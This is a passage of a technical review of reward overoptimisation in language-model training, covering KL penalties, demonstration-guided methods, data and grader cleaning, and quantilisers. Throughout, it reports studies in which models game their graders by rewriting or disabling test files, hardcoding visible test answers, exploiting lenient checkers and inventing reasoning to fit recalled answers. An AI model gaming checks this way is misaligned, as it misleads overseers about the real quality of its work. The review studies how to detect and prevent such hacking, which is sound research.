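These conditions exclude a rater who consistently prefers flattery when the designers want accuracy, because more comparisons from that rater would only make the estimate of the wrong reward more precise. The constants are also large, and one factor is (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. At R = 5, where the best answer would beat the worst 99.3 per cent of the time, this factor is about 22,000.

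The gains were modest. With GPT-4 as judge, the version with imitation had win rates of 56 and 54 per cent against plain DPO in two series of 7-billion-parameter models. Each comparison used only 150 examples, so chance could explain margins this small. Imitation had a clearer effect on the probability of the preferred answers, which stayed higher during training, whereas under plain DPO it kept falling.

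### Aiming for the demonstrators' score

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations to change the target of training. For each prompt, the reward model scores both the policy's output and a human demonstration, and training maximises

−( r(output) − r(demonstration) )²

An answer that scores above the demonstration gets the same penalty as one that scores equally far below it. If the demonstration is the good answer in the three-answer example, the good answer gets a reward of 0, and the hack and the ordinary answer each get −1. This removes the incentive to hack, even though the reward model is as flawed as before.

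In a film-review task, a policy trained only to maximise the reward scored nearly as high as possible, but its text was rated close to zero for naturalness. The calibrated objective avoided this problem without tuning β. In a summarisation task, the demonstrations averaged 4.14 on the reward model and the calibrated policy averaged 4.17, while a policy trained only by imitation scored 0.03.

However, the calibrated summaries averaged 138 tokens and the human ones about 40. Matching a score does not constrain anything the score doesn't measure. When Rita and colleagues also matched length, the average fell to 39 tokens. By the same logic, training would not penalise a hack that scored exactly as well as the demonstration.

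By design, this method also penalises an answer that deserves a higher score than the human one. In the summarisation task, ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty scored 5.64 on the reward model, and a Llama judge rated its summaries at least as successful, factual and natural as the calibrated ones. Rita and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have been good enough to optimise without restraint. The method also requires a demonstration for every training prompt.

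### Demonstrations in reasoning training

Recent recipes for reasoning models mostly use demonstrations to help a policy find correct solutions, and the demonstrator is often another model. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. An automatic check supplied the reward, and they set the KL penalty to zero. Their method, LUFFY, performed best on average among these alternatives:

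| Training method | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Average on three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation alone | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with an added imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

The plain mixed objective did worse than reinforcement learning alone on both sets of benchmarks. Yan and colleagues attribute the weakness of the imitation-based methods to rigid copying of superficial features, including very long answers.

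LUFFY imitates demonstrations more strongly on problems the policy fails to solve. For each problem, it groups one DeepSeek-R1 solution with seven of the policy's own attempts and calculates each solution's advantage as its reward minus the group average. If all seven attempts fail, the average reward is 1/8 and the demonstration's advantage is 7/8, so the update pushes strongly towards it. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the demonstration has no influence. LUFFY also gives extra weight to demonstration steps to which the policy assigned low probability. Without this adjustment, training mainly reinforced steps that were already likely under the policy, and the method's early lead over reinforcement learning alone disappeared.

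LUFFY's benefit was clearest when the policy could not start learning by itself. On a hard set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B trained by reinforcement learning alone ended up earning no reward, because it almost never found a correct answer to learn from. With LUFFY, its reward rose steadily.

*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) reaches a similar result by gradually reducing the weight of the imitation loss during training, which outperformed imitation followed by reinforcement learning on both reasoning and tool-use tasks. Performance seems to suffer mainly when the weight on imitation stays fixed. In both methods, though, the demonstrations stop restraining the policy once it can earn rewards without them, so late in training they would do little to stop it from exploiting any flaw in the automatic check.

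*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) restrains the policy by pulling it toward human demonstrations rather than holding it near a reference policy. It trains a discriminator to tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations, then multiplies the automatic check's score by the discriminator's estimated probability that the output is a demonstration. A correct answer that looks unlike any demonstration therefore earns little reward. Like a KL penalty, this method penalises novelty, but it learns from the demonstrations which differences to penalise.

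They tested this on arithmetic puzzles in which a model could pass by rewriting the test file. Policies that imitated the demonstrations and were then trained with KL weights of 0, 0.001 or 0.01 all hacked more than 96 per cent of the time. With the discriminator, the rate was 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. This happened even though a tenth of the demonstrations, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, contained the hack. Hacking briefly increased around step 30, then fell. Damani and colleagues think it fell because the discriminator had learned to recognise hacking as typical of the policy.

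They argue that a KL penalty works token by token and misses a hack that reuses familiar tokens. But the largest penalty weight they tried was only a tenth of the largest that Liu, Yu and colleagues tried with their judges, so a much heavier penalty might have worked better.

### A reference that is falsely confident

Designers can also fit a reference policy to demonstrations and use the usual KL penalty to keep the trained policy close to it. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that this can fail badly in simulated robotics. Their reference was a neural network that predicted a mean action and a variance for each situation. The variance was reasonable near the demonstrations, but it collapsed towards zero in unfamiliar situations, where it should have grown, so the reference was most certain where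 it had no data.

For bell-curve policies of this kind, the KL divergence includes the term

(policy mean − reference mean)² / (2 × reference variance)

A difference of 0.1 between the means adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence when the reference's standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 nats when it is 0.01. The gradient also grows a hundredfold, and pulls the policy hard towards an action that is only a guess. When Rudner and colleagues held the mean fixed and reduced only the variance, the gradients exploded and learning slowed or collapsed.

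Setting a minimum variance did not solve the problem, because the variance needs to increase away from the demonstrations. The variance of a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, does increase with distance from its data. In a task where a robotic hand opens a door, the team gave every reference the same mean action, which on its own succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. Policies trained with neural-network estimates of the variance succeeded at most 20 per cent of the time, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance approached 100 per cent.

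Language models choose among discrete tokens, so the result does not transfer directly, but a model fitted to a few demonstrations could be similarly overconfident on unfamiliar prompts. The remedy also makes a flawed reward easier to exploit. A suitably uncertain reference relaxes the penalty in situations unlike the demonstrations, so the policy can find hacks there as well as better actions. In the door task, the reward recorded only whether the hand had completed the task, so there was little to exploit.

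### Do demonstrations set a ceiling?

In the mixed objective, the imitation loss lowers the best policy's expected proxy reward by at most γ, however poor the demonstrations are. This is because the formula for the best policy implies that its expected proxy reward is λ − γ, and λ is never below the highest proxy reward available. Silver and Sutton's case against relying on human data suggests that imitation holds a system near human performance, which is too strong a claim for this objective.

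Suppose every human answer earns 1 and a new answer that no human would give earns 10. With γ = 0.5, the best policy gives the new answer about 94 per cent of the time and averages 9.5. The calculation is the same if the new answer is a hack. A small γ therefore permits superhuman answers and undemonstrated hacks equally, and a γ large enough to exclude high-scoring hacks also excludes good new answers with the same scores. This restates the fourth premise of the argument. The calculation assumes that the optimiser can find the new answer, which is often the harder part in practice.

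Human demonstrations do cap performance when the training method penalises novelty itself. Rita and colleagues penalise any score above the demonstrator's. In the method of Damani and colleagues, an ideal discriminator would give zero to any output with features that never occur in the demonstrations, even if the output is correct. But the designer chooses which features the discriminator receives. In their bug-fixing experiment, it compared final programs with human fixes and was not given the policy's reasoning, so it did not constrain that reasoning directly. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent, about as much as with the automatic check alone, while the edits stayed as small as human ones. The discriminator would also miss a hack confined to features it does not receive.

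Demonstrations are only a starting point when their influence fades, as in LUFFY, or when training moves on to the system's own successes, as AlphaProof's did after using human-made proofs. That starting point can matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly teaches a model to solve in one attempt what it could already solve in several, according to *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025).

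A stronger model might demonstrate a task that no human can, but the most capable system has no stronger model to copy. *Adaptive Guidance* offers a substitute for the stronger model by placing guidance in the policy's prompt. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) has the current policy write its own examples with the help of a rationale, keeps those that earn the reward, and trains the policy to reproduce them from the original prompt. These methods can help a policy find solutions it would otherwise miss, but they cannot provide an independent check on the reward, because the reward determines which examples are kept and any hack that earns it becomes a demonstration.

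People may still be able to demonstrate how to work on a task they cannot complete. Someone who cannot solve a programming problem can still show how to leave the test file alone, and a discriminator restricted to that feature would not need a correct solution for comparison. Damani and colleagues did not test this, since their demonstrators could do the tasks, and they leave settings with few demonstrations to future work. The approach would also cover only the misconduct that designers had thought to include among the features.

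## Cleaning the data and the graders

KL penalties and imitation losses do not correct errors in the proxy reward. Data cleaning removes errors from the preference labels used to train a reward model, the examples used to train the reference policy, or the tests and graders that supply verifiable rewards.

In the three-answer example, better preference labels would lower the hack's proxy reward of 2, and cleaner fine-tuning examples would lower its reference probability of 0.01. Repairing a test also lowers the proxy reward, usually all at once, because most tests either pass or fail an output.

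The true reward returns to zero when the hack becomes as likely as the good answer, which happens at

1/β = log [ reference(good) / reference(hack) ] / [ r(hack) − r(good) ]

With the original numbers this is log 9, or 2.20. Cleaning the examples raises the ratio inside the logarithm, and correcting the labels or tests shrinks the denominator. If a correction halves the hack's lead over the good answer, 1/β doubles to 4.39, which postpones the collapse. A correction that removes the whole lead prevents it. If the two answers then score the same, the good answer stays nine times as likely as the hack however small β becomes, and the true reward tends to 0.8. If the hack scores lower, the true reward tends to 1.

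### A rarer hack

Suppose a developer removes most of the hacks from the fine-tuning examples, which cuts the probability the reference policy gives the hack from 0.01 to 0.0001. The ordinary answer gains the probability the hack loses, and the rewards don't change. The table shows this case and two others.

| Hack's reference probability | Peak true reward | 1/β at the peak | 1/β where true reward returns to zero | True reward as β nears 0 |
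|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.144 | 1.21 | 2.20 | −1 |
| 0.001 | 0.455 | 2.82 | 4.50 | −1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.756 | 4.14 | 6.80 | −1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.971 | 6.51 | 11.41 | −1 |

The hundredfold cut raises the 1/β at which true reward returns to zero by log 100, or about 4.6, and every further hundredfold cut adds the same amount. The last column doesn't change. At β = 0.1, the policy still gives the hack 96 per cent of the time after the hundredfold cut. A developer who keeps strengthening the optimisation would have to make hacks exponentially rarer to keep true reward from returning to zero.

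But the peak true reward rises from 0.144 to 0.756, about three quarters of what a perfect policy would earn. This is because the good answer now has time to displace the ordinary one before the hack overtakes it, whereas before the cut the hack took over while the ordinary answer was still common. Cleaning could matter far more than the choice of β for a developer who can stop near the peak.

### More labels and better labels

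Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train their proxy reward models. Below about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. A model that guesses has a validation loss of log 2, or 0.693, and models trained on 2,000 comparisons reached only 0.686. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold reward after optimisation unchanged, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Beyond about 2,000 comparisons, more data led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Larger reward models generally improved faster, but they needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to do much better than chance.

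Every label in these experiments agreed with the gold model, so the overoptimisation occurred without any labelling errors. A reward model is trained on a finite sample and can be wrong about anything outside it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* adds label noise to a similar design and finds more pronounced hacking, though some hacking remains with clean labels. Cleaning labels and collecting more of them therefore address different causes of error, and doing one does not remove the error that the other addresses.

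Strong optimisation can also produce a bad policy when the proxy's average error is small. In the example, the proxy is wrong only about the hack, by 3 points, so its average error under the reference is 0.03. After the hundredfold cut in the hack's probability, the average error is 0.0003. Yet strong optimisation still produces a policy that earns −1 where the best policy would earn 1. This shortfall, called the regret, is as large as it can be in the example. The average error alone would guarantee that the hack doesn't outscore the good answer only if it were below 0.0002.

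Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. For a given data distribution, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some data distributions allow high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises distance from a reference policy. No single error rate therefore makes every reward model safe to optimise.

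Other experiments support Raychev and colleagues' finding that accuracy on a test set is a weak guide. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it, and models of similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the best reward model depended on the starting policy and was not necessarily the most accurate one. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, but their models shared an architecture and a source of labels, which may be why the loss was more informative.

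Unless someone deliberately looks for hacks, cleaning the reference can even make it harder for the reward model to learn that the hack is bad. In the example, if developers sample 90,000 pairs of answers from the original reference, about 1,800 pairs (2 per cent) contain the hack alongside a different answer. After the hundredfold cut, about 18 pairs do.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an attempt to do so. The researchers identified behaviours that a policy had used to exploit a reward model, built about 15,000 new comparisons targeting them, and added these to the original set of roughly 30,000. They then trained a new reward model and ran reinforcement learning again. Scores on MindEval, the benchmark they used to check real performance, still rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. They conclude that a policy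 is likely to find other flaws once training has corrected the known ones.

### Hacks in the fine-tuning data

The data used to train the reference policy can introduce errors. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning by fine-tuning it on solutions from a stronger model, and they commonly keep only the solutions that earn the reward. Solutions that earn the reward by cheating also pass this filter.

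*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in the arithmetic puzzles that Damani and colleagues later used, where a model can edit both the puzzle and the test. o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and 15,599 passed. It had cheated on about 1.2 per cent of those, or fewer than 200, usually because it had failed to find a real solution.

Without any fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on the filtered solutions, several of the others also learned to cheat, although all of them began reinforcement learning with a cheating rate near zero. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate ended above 96 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B's stayed near zero, and some of the smaller models remained below 20 per cent.

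The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat by reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. On HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, the share of the 7B model's passing solutions that cheated rose from 3 to 38 per cent over the two stages of training. It cheated there mostly by hardcoding the answers to visible tests, so it seems to have learned something more general than how to edit one file.

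Khalifa and colleagues then fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and set the share of cheating examples at 5, 10 or 20 per cent. A larger share made cheating begin earlier in all three models they tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cheating rate eventually reached about 80 per cent at every share, so cleaner data only delayed cheating, as the logarithmic effect would suggest. In the two Qwen models, the 5 per cent share also led to less cheating by the end of training, though longer runs might have narrowed this difference.

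Removing every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B worked much better. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true accuracy reached about 78 per cent, the highest of any method tested. This is good evidence for cleaning the data where possible. However, the cleaning required an exact check of every solution, which is easy for arithmetic, and it would not have helped the two models that learned to cheat without any examples.

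How common hacks are at the start of training can determine whether correctness rises or falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) simulated a simple learning problem in which the grader accepts both correct answers and hacks. When hacks made up 10 per cent of the accepted answers at the start, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

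Developers can also screen outputs during reinforcement learning so that hacks don't contribute to updates. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tests this with an ideal monitor that identifies every successful hack. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. The monitor let through answers that tried and failed to overwrite the test, as well as correct answers that overwrote it needlessly. Training on these answers reinforced attempts to overwrite the test, even though no successful hack was rewarded. In other runs, the experimenters avoided this problem by screening with a monitor that raised many false alarms and so caught most attempts too.

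### Tests that accept the wrong thing

An automatic test avoids disagreement between raters, but it can still check too little. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles in which a model sees eastbound and westbound trains and must state the rule that separates them. For example, the rule might be that the eastbound trains are the ones with a red car. The usual checker only confirms that an answer gives every train the right direction, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains instead of stating a rule.

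Helff and colleagues caught such lists by testing each answer on a second version of the puzzle, in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colours and other features. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list fails. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 produced none, while Olmo 3.1, which had the same setup but longer reinforcement learning, produced 13. The models that Helff and colleagues believe had no training on verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o, also produced none.

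More capable models sometimes cheated less. GPT-5 used the shortcut 4 times, while the much weaker GPT-5-nano used it 368 times. Across all models, more than 90 per cent of the shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the puzzles. Helff and colleagues suggest that models turn to the shortcut when finding a rule is too difficult, which would explain why a stronger model uses it less often on the same puzzles. If so, a stronger model could cheat as often as a weaker one once its developers gave it harder tasks.

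They tested the checker's effect by training two copies of a 7B Olmo model for about 500 steps, one against each check. The model trained against the usual checker began to score differently on the two checks around step 250, and the gap ended at about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. The scores stayed together for the model trained against the renaming check. Repairing the grader therefore removed this shortcut without any KL penalty or demonstrations. However, this comparison would miss a shortcut that passed both checks, and the experiment covers only one type of puzzle.

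Tests can also reject good answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes rule-based mathematics checkers that fail to recognise equivalent expressions or different units. In the three-answer example, if such an error lowered the good answer's proxy reward from 1 to 0 while the hack kept its 2, the true reward would decline from the start of optimisation.

### How many errors remain after curation

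Many such errors survive in SWE-bench Pro, a prominent benchmark in which a model must change real software so that hidden tests pass. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated pipeline with a final human judgement found faults in 27.4 per cent of the tasks. Experienced engineers, five of whom reviewed each suspect task, found faults in 34.1 per cent.

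OpenAI had released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix faults in an earlier benchmark. In February 2026 it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in the July audit.

Most of the faults OpenAI found would not reward a hack. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, some prompts left out requirements, and others misled the model. Lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main problem in 4.1 per cent of tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4 per cent according to the engineers. The true figure could be higher, because the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks that a filter had flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit that relied on Claude's analysis of 100 random tasks, found lenient tests to be the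 most common fault. In one task, the tests required a bug that made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of".

The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It might do so by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering the project's actual code or submitting an incomplete fix, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

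SWE-bench Pro is an evaluation, and developers may check their private training tasks more carefully, but they still have to deal with the same kinds of fault. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes deleting later commits from project histories and running each submitted patch in a separate environment, where the model cannot tamper with the test. A judge model then examined every passing submission and gave successful hacks zero reward. Other judges looked for gaps in the tests and for tasks that no attempt solved because the grader was faulty.

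Grading against a correct answer key can still reward the wrong behaviour. In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) studied models that had already seen the answers to their reinforcement-learning problems. Such a model can recall an answer and invent reasoning to fit it, and it passes the check because the answer is right. In their medical experiment, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the main benchmark from 49.5 to 61.2 per cent, but a comparison of correct responses showed that the reasoning had got worse. Lin and colleagues consider it impractical to keep the training stages strictly separate, because that would discard valuable data.

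### When people cannot tell right from wrong

Most of this cleaning requires someone to recognise a wrong output. When people can't do this, more labelling averages out random mistakes but not mistakes that most raters share. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In the three-answer example, raters who mistake the hack for the best answer would give it the top score again on a second look.

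Partial recognition has a less obvious drawback. Suppose reviewers recognise and remove 99 per cent of the hacks in a set of fine-tuning examples. The hack's probability under the reference policy falls about a hundredfold, with the large gain in peak true reward shown in the table. But the remaining hacks are the ones reviewers missed, and further optimisation would make those common. Developers would then find it harder to notice when the true reward had begun to fall.

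Moya and colleagues prove that a grader's feedback alone cannot separate hacks from correct answers, and show that adding a few reliable judgements can help a lot. They trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits, with a grader that checked only the last two. Fine-tuning began with equal numbers of correct and hacked demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the grader's acceptance rate to 99.4 per cent but left only 2.2 per cent of answers correct. When an auditor checked a quarter of the accepted answers, and training used those checks to discourage hacks, 95.2 per cent were correct. However, the auditor knew the right digits, and no such auditor would exist for a task that nobody can check.

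Some checks work without anyone knowing the right answer. The renaming test for the train puzzles relies only on the fact that names should not matter. In *Countdown-Code*, every hack involved editing a protected part of the files, which a simple file comparison detects. When Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for such edits, cheating fell below 20 per cent and true accuracy kept improving. Developers can also look for identical submissions that received different grades. These checks should remain usable when tasks exceed human ability, because they examine how an answer behaves or how the model produced it. They cannot detect an answer that follows every stated rule but is wrong.

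OpenAI expects models to help with this cleaning, since better models can inspect tests and attempted solutions in a depth that was too expensive before. Its reviewers could also consult the project's actual fix, which would not exist for a problem that no person has solved. A model reviewing work on such a problem would have to judge it without a known fix, and a policy could fool it, as one fooled the gold model of Liu, Yu and colleagues.

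## What staying close to a reference guarantees

A limit on distance from the reference policy applies to all outputs alike, so unlike data cleaning, it doesn't depend on somebody recognising errors. It might therefore still give some protection on tasks that nobody can check. The amount of protection depends on how designers measure distance and on the kind of error in the reward.

### Quantilisers

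In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantiliser, which ranks outputs by proxy reward and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their reference probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then samples from the kept outputs in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each kept output has probability reference(y)/q and every other output has probability zero, which guarantees that no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

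Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_policy[c] = Σ policy(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (reference(y)/q) · c(y) = E_reference[c] / q

Sampling from the top hundredth of the reference therefore multiplies any expected harm by at most 100, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. A policy that guarantees this for every possible harm must make each output at most 100 times as likely as the reference does, since a single output could cause all the harm. Among policies that obey this cap, the quantiliser earns the most proxy reward, because it gives the top-ranked outputs as much probability as the cap allows.

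Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can return an output y only if at least one of the n draws from the reference policy is y, which happens with probability at most n · reference(y). Its expected harm, on any non-negative measure, is therefore at most n times that of the reference policy.

In the three-answer example, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 keeps the good answer and the hack, and gives the good answer 90 per cent of the time. Its expected true reward is 0.8, whereas no KL penalty gave more than 0.144. The quantiliser does better because how far an output scores above the cutoff doesn't affect its probability, so the hack's extra point doesn't make it more likely. But the result depends on choosing a suitable q. At q = 0.02 the good answer and the hack are equally likely and the expected true reward is zero, and at q = 0.01 the policy always gives the hack.

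The guarantee also limits expected cost only to 1/q times the reference's, which developers may not know, especially if the reference is a learned imitation of people. If the reference causes a disaster once in every million outputs, a quantiliser with q = 0.001 could cause one in every thousand. This factor compounds over separate decisions. An agent that quantilises each of ten successive actions at q = 0.1 could make some ten-action sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference, so the guarantee is useful only if it applies to whole plans.

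### How far a KL budget can raise a rare event

A KL budget limits the average log of the probability ratio, but not the ratio for any particular output. To find what this allows, take any set of outputs, such as all those that cause some disaster. Let p be its total probability under the reference and P its total probability under the new policy. The smallest KL divergence that allows this change is

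P · log(P/p) + (1 − P) · log((1 − P)/(1 − p))

A policy achieves this minimum if it multiplies every probability inside the set by P/p and every probability outside it by (1 − P)/(1 − p). Any other way of distributing the same totals adds a KL divergence within one of the two groups, and a KL divergence is never negative.

Setting the expression equal to the budget and solving for P gives the highest probability the event can reach. If the event's reference probability is one in a million, this maximum is about 9.5 per cent under a budget of 1 nat and about 76 per cent under 10 nats. The last column of the table gives the maximum for a quantiliser with q = e⁻¹⁰, whose KL divergence is also 10 nats.

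| Reference probability | Budget of 0.1 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats | Quantiliser at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 2.2% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% | 0.002% |
| One in a trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% | 0.000002% |

An event's rarity under the reference policy gives little protection under a KL budget. If the event has probability p under the reference, a budget of K nats caps its probability under the new policy at no more than (K + log 2)/log(1/p), which shrinks slowly as p falls. With a budget of 1 nat, making a one-in-a-million event a million times rarer lowers the cap only from 9.5 to 4.3 per cent, whereas a quantiliser's cap would fall by a factor of a million.

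Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference can differ greatly in how far they can raise the probability of a rare event. Best-of-n with 60,000 samples, the largest number Gao and colleagues used, has a KL divergence of about 10 nats and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 6 per cent. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could raise it to 76 per cent at the same KL divergence if the proxy reward favoured that event strongly enough.

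### Errors with heavy tails

The ceiling falls so slowly that a KL budget doesn't limit expected costs or rewards that grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity. Kwa and colleagues build their main theorem on this weakness. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how often the error is extremely large under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), for example like 1/t². In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, that chance shrinks at least exponentially fast.

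Their theorem says that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite mean, some policy achieves any desired average proxy reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs the policy directly. Choose a high cutoff t and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs add at least about (c/t) · t = c to the average proxy reward. Their KL cost is at most about

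(c/t) · log(1/p)

where p is the reference probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the cutoff rises. With an exponential tail, log(1/p) grows in proportion to t, and the cost levels off instead. The table shows the exact costs for c = 10.

| Cutoff t | Probability of scoring above t under the new policy | KL if p = 1/t² | KL if p = e^(−t) |
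|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Proxy reward rises by at least about 10 points in every row. If c also grows, for example as the square root of t, the gain grows without bound and the KL divergence under the power law still goes to zero.

Such a policy behaves like the reference almost all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference's average as the KL divergence approaches zero, so the policy's proxy reward can grow without limit while its true reward doesn't improve. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model can produce any reweighting of finished texts by adjusting its token probabilities. Kwa and colleagues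 also note that the weakness remains if designers apply the KL penalty to the states an agent visits instead of its actions.

A quantiliser rules out this failure because its cap also limits how much any non-negative reward can grow. Even under a KL penalty, a training run would normally have to sample the extreme outputs to learn them, and developers could notice scores in the millions. That safeguard would be weaker if a system could work out how its reward is calculated and aim for such outputs without sampling them first.

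### Light tails and independent errors

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The paper's proof assumes what it needs to show, that the true reward goes to infinity. For tails that fall faster than any exponential, a short argument proves this. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each output by exp((true reward + error)/β), which equals exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). If the true reward and the error are independent, the error's factor cancels from the distribution of the true reward, leaving the same distribution as if training had used the true reward itself. The average true reward therefore rises towards its upper limit, which here is infinite.

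If the true reward and the error are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, the effect of optimisation can be calculated exactly. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises the true reward by 10 and the proxy by 20. Half of the proxy's increase is error, as in the noise model of Gao and colleagues, but more optimisation never reverses the gain in true reward. This policy diverges from the reference by 100 nats, so a developer whose errors are this harmless would give up a large gain in true reward by enforcing a small divergence budget.

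Independence is a demanding condition. The three-answer example violates it, because the proxy's only error is on the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues give another example, in which the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet almost all extreme proxy scores come from outputs with mediocre true rewards, because a large error is more likely than a large true reward. As one selects for ever higher scores, the expected true reward tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because outputs with true rewards near the top of that range need a smaller error to reach a given score. The expected true reward still stops improving.

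They think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall even though reward models seem to have light tails. Outputs with large errors may tend to have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

The paper also analyses keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantiliser does. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, raising the threshold increases the true reward without limit, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true reward, the true reward returns to the reference's average, because the scores that pass the threshold come almost entirely from large errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, a quantiliser therefore limits harm, but a very small q gives no benefit.

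Their simulations of best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples agree with this. With normal errors, the true reward rose throughout. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, it began to fall after about 100 to 1,000 samples in five of six combinations, although the true reward varied twice as much as the error. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, the true reward never rose much above zero.

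### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama text because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

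Random samples reveal little about the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.2377, compared with 0.3329 for ordinary Llama text, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.70. Consider a policy that produces this sequence 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

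and its gain in proxy reward is

0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019

The paper reports a gain of 0.02571, which would be correct if Llama's average score were −0.3329, so a minus sign may be missing. Either figure is tiny for such a large KL divergence. A quantiliser that kept only the best of roughly every 630,000 answers would have the same divergence, 13.35 nats, and Kwa and colleagues expect this kind of selection to gain far more.

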